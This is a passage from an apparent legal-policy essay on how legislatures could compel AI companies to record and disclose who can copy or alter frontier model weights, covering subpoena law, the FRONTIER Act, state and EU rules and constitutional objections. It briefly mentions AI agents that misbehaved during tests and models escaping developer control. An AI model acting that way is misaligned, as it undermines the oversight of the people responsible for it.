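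According to these accounts, Hawley asked about controls and decisions. None of the accounts mentions a request for a list of people with privileged access. Internal messages show who sent them, so a full response would still probably identify the managers who let the tests continue after the agents misbehaved. It would be less likely to identify an engineer who could copy the weights but had nothing to do with the incident.

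Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter, the president of METR, urged the government and companies to publish more about models' capabilities and about incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. OpenAI gave reporters the same statement it had given about Van Hollen's request. By December 2026, neither a fuller reply to Hawley nor a subpoena from him seems to have become public.

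Of these demands, the April letter from Grassley and Banks remains the closest to a request for an access record, since the senators asked for head counts and sensitive roles. Grassley chairs a full committee, so he was in a better position than Casar to insist. But the text published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks ends by inviting the companies to say what support from Congress they would find useful, which a chair preparing a subpoena would not usually do. The Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity made a milder request, jointly asking OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Members can ask questions at a briefing, but they often leave without documents.

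A voluntary request from Congress can come with the threat of a subpoena. In November, three House chairmen wanted to question Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia about the smuggling of AI chips to China. The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) reports that they gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to accept a closed-door interview "or a subpoena will be issued" by the Foreign Affairs Committee. Huang appeared on 1 December and answered questions under oath, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

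The interview lasted almost 12 hours. Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He said he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with the President. An executive asked to say from memory which engineers could copy a model's weights eight months earlier might truthfully give the same answer. A dated record of who had access would settle the question, if someone had kept one.

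### From subpoena to court order

In the House, most committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. Many Senate committees require either the ranking member's consent or a vote. The subpoena describes the documents and sets a deadline for producing them. The company's lawyers then usually negotiate with committee staff, which resolves most disputes. Staff may accept fewer documents, redactions or a later date.

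If the company still refuses, the chair rules on its objections. The committee can then vote to recommend that the full chamber hold the company or its chief executive in contempt. If the chamber agrees, it has three ways to enforce the subpoena.

The first is prosecution. A statute dating from 1857 makes it a crime to defy a congressional subpoena, punishable by one to twelve months in jail and a fine. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. But a conviction does not force the person to hand over the documents, and Congress cannot bring the charge itself. It refers the case to the United States attorney in Washington, who works for the Justice Department, and the Department has long claimed the right to decline to prosecute.

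A new majority will control congressional committees when the next Congress convenes in January. The Standard's *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* describes these committees as able to compel testimony and documents "under threat of prosecution". But Trump remains president until January 2029, so his Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. An AI company on good terms with the White House might not take the threat very seriously.

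Congress can enforce a subpoena through a civil lawsuit without relying on a prosecutor. A statute lets the Senate ask a federal court to order a private party to comply, and the House can authorise a suit by resolution. A judge can hold anyone who disobeys the order in contempt of court and fine them until they comply. But this process is slow. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the advertising website Backpage, in October 2015. The Senate voted to sue him in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to produce the documents in August, ten months after the subpoena. In that time, an AI company could release several models and replace many of the people on its access record.

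The chamber's remaining option is to arrest the person itself. The Supreme Court has upheld this power, but neither chamber has used it since the 1930s.

A company can also try to wait out a House subpoena, which lapses when that Congress ends. A subpoena that a Republican chair issued in December 2026 would expire within weeks unless the new House reissued it.

A state attorney general can often act faster because no committee has to vote. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company around the end of September over cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to providing information. But Bonta is a law enforcement official, and California's legislators have no automatic right to see what he collects.

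### What the Supreme Court requires of a subpoena

The Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel evidence for them. The Senate was investigating how Harry Daugherty had run the Justice Department as attorney general, and it summoned his brother Mally, the president of a bank in Ohio. Mally refused to come, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court upheld the arrest, reasoning that a legislature can't legislate well about conditions it doesn't understand, and that people who have the relevant information don't always volunteer it. The Senate could investigate without a pending bill because the subject was one "on which legislation could be had" and the information would help it legislate.

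Thirty years later, in *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned the contempt conviction of John Watkins, a labour organiser. Watkins had told the House Committee on Un-American Activities about his own dealings with the Communist Party and about people he believed were still members, but he refused to discuss people he thought had left. The contempt statute covers only questions "pertinent to the question under inquiry", and the committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so Watkins had no fair way to tell whether its questions were pertinent. Chief Justice Earl Warren also wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

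Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court took much of this back. Lloyd Barenblatt, a former university instructor, refused to tell the same committee whether he was or had been a Communist. The Court found that the committee had explained its subject, Communist infiltration of education, well enough for him to see why the questions were relevant. The justices held, five to four, that the government's interest outweighed his interest in keeping his associations private. They added that courts should not strike down an inquiry because of legislators' motives if Congress is pursuing a legitimate legislative purpose.

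Congress may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure, but judges seldom ask whether that is its members' motive. A committee chair can therefore satisfy *Watkins* by putting a proper purpose in writing.

*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) makes it even harder to stop a subpoena. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses near military bases and supported newspapers critical of the Vietnam War. The group sued to block the subpoena, arguing that the records would reveal its donors. The Court refused to intervene, holding that the subpoena was part of the subcommittee's legislative work. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from having to answer in court for such work. The justices also noted that an investigation can be legitimate even if it leads nowhere.

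As a result, a company generally can't sue a committee to cancel a subpoena. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections as a defence if the chamber sues or a prosecutor brings charges. Few executives want to test a legal theory that way. The Court set a stricter test in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), but only for subpoenas seeking a President's personal papers.

### A subpoena for the invented laboratory's record

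Suppose a Senate committee subpoenas an AI laboratory's access record. The committee says it is considering a law on the security of model weights and wants to know whether one person can copy or alter a frontier model without anyone else's approval.

The demand's purpose is clearly legitimate under *McGrain*, since Congress can regulate companies that sell AI across the country. The columns for roles, powers and dates are also pertinent. A senator deciding whether to require two people's approval before anyone copies model weights would want to know that 20 people can copy them now and that three administrators could give themselves the same power.

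The laboratory's best argument would be that senators can write a law about storage engineers without knowing their names, so the committee wants the names only to expose the engineers. The laboratory could offer to replace each name with a code. If engineer 17 appeared under both training and storage, the committee would still see that one person had kept both sets of permissions.

That would be a sensible compromise, but a court would probably not force the committee to accept it. The committee could reply that it needs the names to choose witnesses, or to check whether anyone on the list also works for the government or a competitor. Either reason connects the names to the inquiry, and after *Eastland* a judge is unlikely to demand proof that the committee could not do without them. The engineers also have a weaker claim than Barenblatt, who lost even though he was asked about his politics,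 because this committee would be asking about their access to systems at work. The laboratory's position would improve if the chair had said in public that he wanted to shame the engineers, or if the subpoena covered only those who belonged to a particular party.

Trade secrecy would not excuse the laboratory from complying. Congress does not consider itself bound by court protections for confidential business information, and a confidentiality clause in a private contract can't override a valid subpoena. In practice the laboratory would ask for conditions, which might include having committee staff read the record at the company's office or agree to keep it off the internet. The conditions could also include omitting the name of the server where the weights are stored, which a hacker could use and the committee does not need for its stated purpose.

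Employee privacy is a more serious concern, but it also gives the laboratory little ground for refusing. No general federal privacy law stops a company from naming its staff in response to a valid subpoena. The committee might also publish what it receives. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), parents sued after a House committee published a report on Washington's schools that named children in accounts of poor test results and misbehaviour. The Supreme Court held that the members and their staff were immune from the lawsuit for preparing the report and voting to publish it, though officials who distributed it to the public might not be. An engineer whom a senator named in a committee report would have little hope of compensation from the senator. The laboratory therefore has a better chance of protecting the names before it hands them over, while the committee still wants the records.

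The committee might have more trouble with gaps in the record. If the laboratory did not know the cloud technician's name, the committee would have to send a second subpoena to the cloud company. Under *Eastland*, the laboratory would find it very hard to block that subpoena, and the cloud company might not care enough to resist.

The biggest gap would arise if the laboratory had never drawn up a table of who controls privileged access. The committee could demand account lists and approval emails, and staff could try to assemble a table from those. It could also call the head of security to testify. But it could not order the company to create a record or update one every month. Destroying files to obstruct a committee's investigation is a crime, but an executive who routinely deleted messages before any investigation began has probably not broken that law. Only a standing legal duty to create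 and keep these records would fix this, and such a duty raises its own constitutional questions.

### Orders to ministers and to companies in Australia

The main Australian case on a legislature's power to demand documents concerns papers held by the government. In 1995 and 1996 the Legislative Council, the upper house of the New South Wales parliament, called for various government documents. The state cabinet decided not to comply. Michael Egan, the state's Treasurer and a member of the Council, held some of the papers, so the Council suspended him and its usher removed him from the chamber. Egan sued for trespass.

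In *Egan v Willis* (1998) the High Court of Australia held that the New South Wales Legislative Council had an implied power to order a minister who was one of its members to produce state papers, and to suspend him for a limited time if he refused. The reasoning depends on the Australian system of government, in which ministers sit in parliament and answer to it. An American cabinet secretary is not a member of Congress, so neither chamber could suspend one. The senators who wrote to the administration in August about access to Anthropic's models, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office, therefore could not have used the threat of suspension to get a reply.

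*Egan* is of limited use against an AI company. OpenAI's internal staff records are not state papers, and Altman is not a member of any Australian parliament. The Council could order a minister to produce a list of the people who could alter an OpenAI model that a New South Wales department used, but only if the department had already obtained that list from OpenAI.

To get the company's own records, an Australian parliament has to use its powers over witnesses. Federal parliamentary committees can generally obtain authority to summon private people and documents, and either house can punish someone who defies a summons without reasonable excuse. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to 5,000 Australian dollars for a person and 25,000 for a company. The fine would be too small to matter to OpenAI. The threat of prison might worry its staff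 in Australia, but the engineers who can copy its model weights mostly work in the United States, where an Australian committee would struggle to enforce a summons.

The Australian parliamentary hearing with OpenAI in October 2026 depended on a different power from the one in *Egan*, because a private company was answering for itself. A company with customers and government contracts in a country has commercial reasons to attend such a hearing, but much less reason to bring a list of its engineers.

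## Laws that would make companies record and report names

A committee can subpoena an access record only if the company has already made one. Congress could pass a law requiring every frontier developer to make one and keep it current, but no American AI law or bill seems to do this explicitly. The closest federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, AI companies would identify several groups of people to the government, but few of those people would have privileged access.

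### People the FRONTIER Act would identify

A company becomes a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties involving names apply to "large" developers, which over the previous 36 months had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

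To build or run a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement every year with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did at any time in the previous five years. It would also have to name three contacts, the first of whom would receive the government's inquiries. Filing false information would cost the company $10,000 a day.

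A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no such shareholder, so its statement would probably list no owners. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta but far less than half of the shares. Whether Meta would have to name him depends on what an "interest" in a company means, which the bill does not define.

Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. The lead auditor would sign the audit report, which would list everyone who worked on the audit. In the report, the auditor would also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. The auditor would probably name those people or give their titles, though the bill does not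 require either.

If the invented laboratory were a large developer, these documents would name its main investors, three contacts and the auditors, and would probably mention the head of safety, but they could omit all 48 people on its access record.

### What would reach the auditor, the government and Congress

The auditor could learn much more than the audit report must contain. The bill would require the company to give the auditor access to the "records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. This would usually include an access record, because the safety framework has to explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and an auditor can hardly check this without finding out who can open the files. But the company could make the auditor read the record on its premises and forbid note-taking, and the auditor would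 have no duty to report the names to anyone.

It is unclear how much of the audit report the Under Secretary would see. One provision requires the company to send a redacted copy, but another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. That should include the audit report, which the company must also publish. A cautious company would presumably rely on the first provision.

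Officials would have a better chance of getting names from very large developers. These companies would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed body that would assess their safety and report at least every six months. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for its unredacted reports and the supporting materials. If the assessors had kept a copy of the access record, officials could obtain it this way, but only if they thought to request it.

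Congress would receive very little of this. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on safety incidents. A theft of weights would therefore appear as part of a total, probably without the company's name, let alone the names of the people who could have done it. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress each year on the market for verification organisations, but that report would cover the assessors' independence, not the companies' staff.

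The bill exempts the verification reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records. That Act does not allow agencies to withhold anything from Congress, so a committee could still demand the reports from the Under Secretary. However, the Under Secretary would have to restrict incident reports to personnel with "a specific need to know", and an official could cite that rule to avoid answering a committee.

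Under the bill, the government could require companies to record and report names without another vote in Congress. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including the parts on weight security and internal governance, and could add to the required contents of incident reports. The Under Secretary could therefore require large developers to keep a dated list of everyone who can copy the weights and to attach it when they report a theft. A company might challenge this regulation in court by arguing that Congress would have mentioned names if it had wanted them. Such arguments have been easier to win since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Even if the regulation survived, a later Under Secretary could repeal it.

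### Emergency orders and state laws

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act deals most directly with individual access. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including inside the company, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could bar one executive or all contractors from a model while everyone else kept using it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

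The Secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days, so if an order named an engineer, Congress would learn the name. But this would happen only in an emergency. The Secretary would also need to know who had access before writing such an order, and nothing else in the bill ensures this.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what worries Forethought. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chief executive who used an obedient model to gather political power would be supervising it closely, so Section 8 would often not apply. The definition also excludes risks from lawful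 activity of the federal government.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the section targets. The ban would probably also cover a state law requiring access records, because such a law would compel a developer to disclose part of how it manages catastrophic risk. A state could still require the record before buying a company's AI, since the bill lets states set their own procurement rules.

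### The bill's status in December 2026

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The bill's two main sponsors may no longer agree on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November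 but had not released bill text a week later. None of the reported changes would require a list of people with access, but they would give a state that wanted to require one a better chance of keeping its own law.

*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reported that in late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress began. It described the bill as including a new centre at the Commerce Department with $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act contains no such centre, so he may have meant the Great American AI Act, the wider draft that he and Trahan released in June.

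The competing proposals do not seem to demand names either. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but Broadband Breakfast mentions no duty to identify the people who can do it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the main duties in Anthropic's draft bill, including safety plans, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but no access record. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for frontier safety laws in 2027, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain while a Republican holds the presidency.

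### State laws and the European code

The state laws resemble the FRONTIER Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an access record.

| Law or code | Status | Whose identity the company records or reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No named staff | Not applicable; incident reports go to the state's emergency services office |
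| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Main owners and contact people | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Apparently no list of staff with access | State authorities, for any reports |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | People authorised to reach unreleased weights | The company itself; the European Commission can request information |

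California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, including against insiders. They must also report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The office may pass these reports to the legislature after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not require a company to name the engineers involved in an incident, but if it did so voluntarily, California legislators could see the names. Legislators would not see names in the FRONTIER Act's annual summary.

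New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, much like the one in the federal bill. The Illinois law's requirements are less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a frontier model safety bill, and Trahan's office groups it with the other two as a closely related law. This suggests it covers transparency, audits and incidents, none of which would normally involve a staff list.

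The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Under its security chapter, signatories are to explicitly authorise each person who can reach unreleased weights and review those authorisations at least every six months. They should also run background checks on those people or meet the same security goals another way. To do this, a company would almost have to keep something close to an access record for the first two of the six powers.

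The code does not require companies to send that record to anyone. They describe their security measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the Commission can request more information if needed to check compliance. The European Parliament would get the names only if the company or the Commission handed them over. Europe has therefore gone further than the United States in getting companies to keep records, but no further in giving legislators access to those records.

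### How the government identifies people with access to pathogens

The closest working precedent for a names requirement is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. Congress expanded the program in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators and killed five people.

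A laboratory first registers with one of the agencies and appoints a responsible official. Every person who needs access to the pathogens then submits personal details and fingerprints, which the FBI checks against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Some people are barred from access, such as those under indictment for a serious crime. If the check finds nothing disqualifying, the agency approves the person for up to three years. The laboratory keeps a current list of approved people, logs who enters the rooms where it stores the pathogens, and tells the agency immediately if it ends someone's access.

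The programme also defines access more broadly than the April letter from Grassley and Banks does. It counts anyone who possesses a pathogen or has "the ability to gain possession" of it. By that definition, the invented laboratory would have to count its three administrators, so it could not report a figure below 23. The FBI also checks executives who manage either the pathogens or the staff who handle them, so the equivalent rule for AI would cover the head of security and probably the chief executive.

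Such a list helped investigators of the 2001 attacks narrow the field of suspects. FBI scientists linked the spores to a flask at an army laboratory in Maryland, and agents then investigated the people who had access to it. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, was responsible. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, vetting under the new rules failed to identify the attacker, who kept working with anthrax for years.

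The precedent does not fit AI very well in at least two ways. An FBI check can take weeks, while an AI company may change its engineers' permissions every day. The larger problem for a legislature is that the names go to the executive branch. Congress showed that it can require private organisations to identify everyone with access to something dangerous, but it chose to receive annual figures on thefts, losses and releases instead of the names.

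### The Corporate Transparency Act

A law that makes companies report names can also lose most of its effect without Congress repealing it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The Act required most small companies in the United States to give the Treasury's financial crimes office the names, birth dates, addresses and identity document numbers of the people who owned or controlled them.

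The Act required companies to name anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it, which included senior officers and others with a large influence over important decisions. A legislator could use the same test for AI, but it would miss an engineer who can copy the weights and has no say in how the company is run.

In March 2025 the Treasury exempted from reporting every company formed in the United States and US citizens who owned foreign companies. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report. The Treasury relied on a clause that let it exempt kinds of company whose information would not be useful. A law that required AI companies to name people with privileged access could fail in the same way if it let the Secretary of Commerce decide who was exempt. The administration could then remove a requirement that Congress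 had created partly to oversee it.

Even before 2025, the Act did not cover the largest AI companies, where privileged access is concentrated. It exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, over $5 million in revenue and an American office, because the government already knew a good deal about them.

### Sending names directly to Congress

Under the pathogen programme and the Corporate Transparency Act, names go to an executive agency, but the Constitution does not require this. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, for example, lobbying firms register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, both officers of Congress. The firms name the individual lobbyists who work for each client and update this information every quarter. If a firm ignores a warning from either officer, that officer refers the firm to the United States attorney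 in Washington, who can sue.

A similar law could require AI companies to file their access records with an officer of Congress. The companies would be less able to use the administration as a shield, and the administration could not exempt them by regulation. But the administration would still control enforcement, as it does when Congress refers a contempt case for prosecution.

The comparison with lobbying has limits. Congress has an obvious reason to know who lobbyists are, since they try to influence it, but a storage engineer at an AI company may never speak to a legislator. Lobbying registers are also public, and few people would want a public list of everyone who can copy a frontier model.

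### First Amendment objections

Congress could require each very large developer to keep a dated record of everyone who held any of the six powers or controlled access to them. The developer would file the record every three months with an officer of Congress, who would keep it confidential. An inspector could visit the company to compare the filed copy with the original.

The company might first argue that the law violated its employees' freedom of association, relying on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors, and had accidentally put almost 2,000 of these confidential filings on a public website. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It held that a law compelling people to disclose their associations must serve an important government interest and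 be narrowly tailored to it, even if the government means to keep the names secret.

The state collected lists from about 60,000 charities each year in case it needed them to investigate fraud. Its staff rarely used them, and the trial court found no concrete case where having a list in advance had helped an investigation. The state could have asked for the names when it suspected a particular charity.

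An AI company's engineers would have a weaker objection to disclosure than the donors in *Bonta*. Giving money to a political charity expresses a view, and donors may stop if the government finds out, whereas an engineer with a login to the weights is doing a job. A court would therefore probably not apply the *Bonta* test unless the record also revealed who belonged to a group, for instance because an advocacy group's researchers had unrestricted use of a model.

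If a court did apply it, the law would fit its purpose better than California's, because it would cover a handful of companies instead of 60,000 charities. Congress could also justify collecting the names in advance by arguing that a chief executive under suspicion might change the company's own copy. But after *Bonta*, Congress would be unwise to offer this only as a theory, and would do well to hold hearings first and look for cases in which investigators could not establish who had access.

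The company's other First Amendment argument would be that the law forces it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers advertising "no win, no fee" services to say that clients might still owe costs. The state needed only a reasonable justification, because it was requiring "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyers' own services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to tell patients about state-funded abortions.

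Lower courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies beyond advertising. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington limited it to advertising and product labels, and struck down part of a rule that made companies say whether their minerals might have financed war in central Africa. But four years earlier the same court had rejected an investment firm's challenge to a requirement that it report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A confidential list of names and permissions looks much more like that report than like a public statement about war.

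Keeping the reports confidential would not remove every legal risk. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state law requiring online businesses to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material and to give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request. The businesses would not have had to publish the assessments, but the judges objected to making a company give opinions on a controversial subject. By that reasoning, requiring a company to record whether each engineer could copy the weights would be legally safer than requiring it to rate how dangerous each engineer was. The names requirement might even be easier to defend than the risk assessments in the FRONTIER Act, which call for much more judgement.

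### Fourth Amendment objections

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would matter most when an inspector came to check a company's own record of names. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that made them record each guest's name, address and car, and show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

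The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, review the demand before they faced punishment. The justices did not object to the duty to keep the register. They also refused to treat hotels as one of the few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, where inspectors need less permission. AI companies would probably count as ordinary businesses too, at least until Congress regulates them much more heavily.

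A law could order a company to keep an access record, but an inspector who demanded it on the spot would have to let the company object to a judge first. The FRONTIER Act sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating its reporting rules. If a similar fine kept growing while the judge considered the objection, the company could argue that the fine deterred it from using its right to object. Congress could prevent this by pausing the fine until the judge ruled.

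The regular filing would be easier to defend than the inspection. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld requirements that banks keep records of their customers and report large cash transactions. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in December 2025 to reject a Fourth Amendment challenge to the Corporate Transparency Act. The engineers could add little to the company's case, because the information would come from the company's files rather than their own.

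### The best arguments for and against the law

Supporters of the law should stress how little it would require. A few companies would report information already in their login systems, and Congress would have its copy before anything went wrong. A subpoena would get Congress the information only afterwards, and an auditor is paid by the company it inspects.

Opponents could accept almost all of this and still object to reporting names. The company could file permanent codes instead, as the invented laboratory might offer to do under a subpoena, and Congress could demand the name behind a code if it had a reason. A judge applying *Bonta* would want to know why codes were not enough.

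Supporters answer that somebody has to hold the key linking codes to names, and if the company holds it, a dishonest chief executive can change the key instead of the record. This is a good answer, but it shows only that someone outside the company should have the names. A law could give the key to an outside auditor or a court instead of Congress.

The stronger form of the law, which requires names, would probably survive a challenge because *Bonta* is unlikely to apply to people who hold permissions at work. The coded form would be safer if *Bonta* did apply. Both forms would cover only companies, so neither would reveal which officials had obtained access for themselves or decided who else could have it. A duty to record that would have to fall on the executive branch.

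## The President's authority over who gets sensitive access

If Congress told federal agencies to record which officials have privileged access to frontier AI, the President could object that the Constitution leaves decisions about sensitive access to him. No company could raise that objection.

1. The President commands the armed forces and is responsible for national security.
2. That role includes deciding who may have access to sensitive information.
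3. Frontier AI is sensitive in the same way.
4. Congress therefore may not interfere with the President's decisions about access to frontier AI, or demand the details of them.

The Trump administration does not seem to have publicly made this whole argument about AI. But earlier administrations used the first two premises to resist telling Congress about classified information. In 2026, officials started deciding who could use particular AI models, so the third premise is worth testing.

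The conclusion does not follow from the premises. The President commands the army, but Congress sets its size and budget, so a presidential power is not necessarily exclusive. To exclude Congress, the argument would need a stronger second premise, that *only* the President decides who has access. The conclusion also fails to distinguish between restricting access and requiring a record of it. A statute barring the White House chief of staff from using an unrestricted model would interfere with the President's decision, but one requiring someone to record that the chief of staff has a login would leave that decision unchanged.

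### A labourer's security clearance

Lawyers who defend the second premise usually start with the case of Thomas Egan, who began work in 1981 at a naval base in Bremerton, Washington, where the Navy serviced its Trident nuclear submarines. Every job there counted as sensitive, so he needed a security clearance to keep his. In 1983 the Navy denied him one, citing convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, his failure to list two earlier firearms convictions on his application, and his admission of past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he thought the form did not ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had given him no trouble for three years. The Navy stood by its decision and, having no non-sensitive job to offer him, dismissed him.

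Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal body that hears appeals from dismissed government employees. Both sides agreed that he was entitled to a hearing but disagreed about what the Board could examine. The Navy thought the Board could check only that the job required a clearance, that the Navy had refused one and that it had followed the proper procedure. Egan wanted the Board to decide whether the refusal was justified. Justice Harry Blackmun (1988), writing for a five-to-three majority in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, held that the Board had no authority to do so.

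He based this largely on statute. Congress had given the Board power to review dismissals, long suspensions and a few other penalties, but not clearance refusals. An agency also may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so it must refuse in doubtful cases, whereas the Board requires an agency to show that the evidence favours its decision. Blackmun thought it very unlikely that Congress had meant the Board to second-guess the Navy in this way.

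The case became famous for what Blackmun wrote about the Constitution. He wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information, and to judge who is trustworthy enough for an executive branch job that involves it, comes mainly from the President's position as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". He also reasoned that an outside body without the right expertise cannot sensibly review a prediction about whether someone will give away secrets. But he included an exception for Congress, writing that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

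### Narrow and broad readings of Egan

Justice Department officials have since cited *Egan* to Congress as if it had settled who controls secrets. In 2003 an assistant attorney general told a Senate committee that the President has "exclusive power" over security clearances. In 2007 Attorney General Michael Mukasey cited the case in a letter to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to support the claim that the President has constitutional control over national security information.

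These examples come from *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) by Louis Fisher, then a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress. Fisher thought the officials were citing the case for something the Court had not decided. The justices had asked the parties only what the statute allowed, and the Justice Department had argued in its own brief that the case depended on what Congress intended. Both sides were parts of the executive branch, so Congress's right to information never came up. And a power that exists without a statute does not necessarily survive a statute to the contrary. Fisher also found Justice Blackmun's one-page summary of the case in his papers. Its four lines on the holding concern only what the statute let the Board do.

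Fisher worked for Congress, and his reading favors Congress, just as the Justice Department's favors the President. He is right about what the Court held, but he may rely too heavily on the "unless Congress" clause, because Blackmun was describing when courts will intervene. The clause implies that Congress could have let the Board review clearances, but it does not show that Congress could order the President to give a clearance to somebody he distrusts. No statute of that kind was before the Court. Judges have not settled the matter. By 2009, more than 180 reported decisions had referred to *Egan*, and Fisher found that some quoted its language about deference but left out the condition.

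Government practice counts against the claim that the President's power over clearances is exclusive. Since 2008, for example, a statute has barred agencies from giving a clearance to anyone who is addicted to a controlled substance or uses one illegally. If only the President could decide who is trustworthy enough for a clearance, that statute would be unconstitutional, but agencies have followed it under presidents of both parties.

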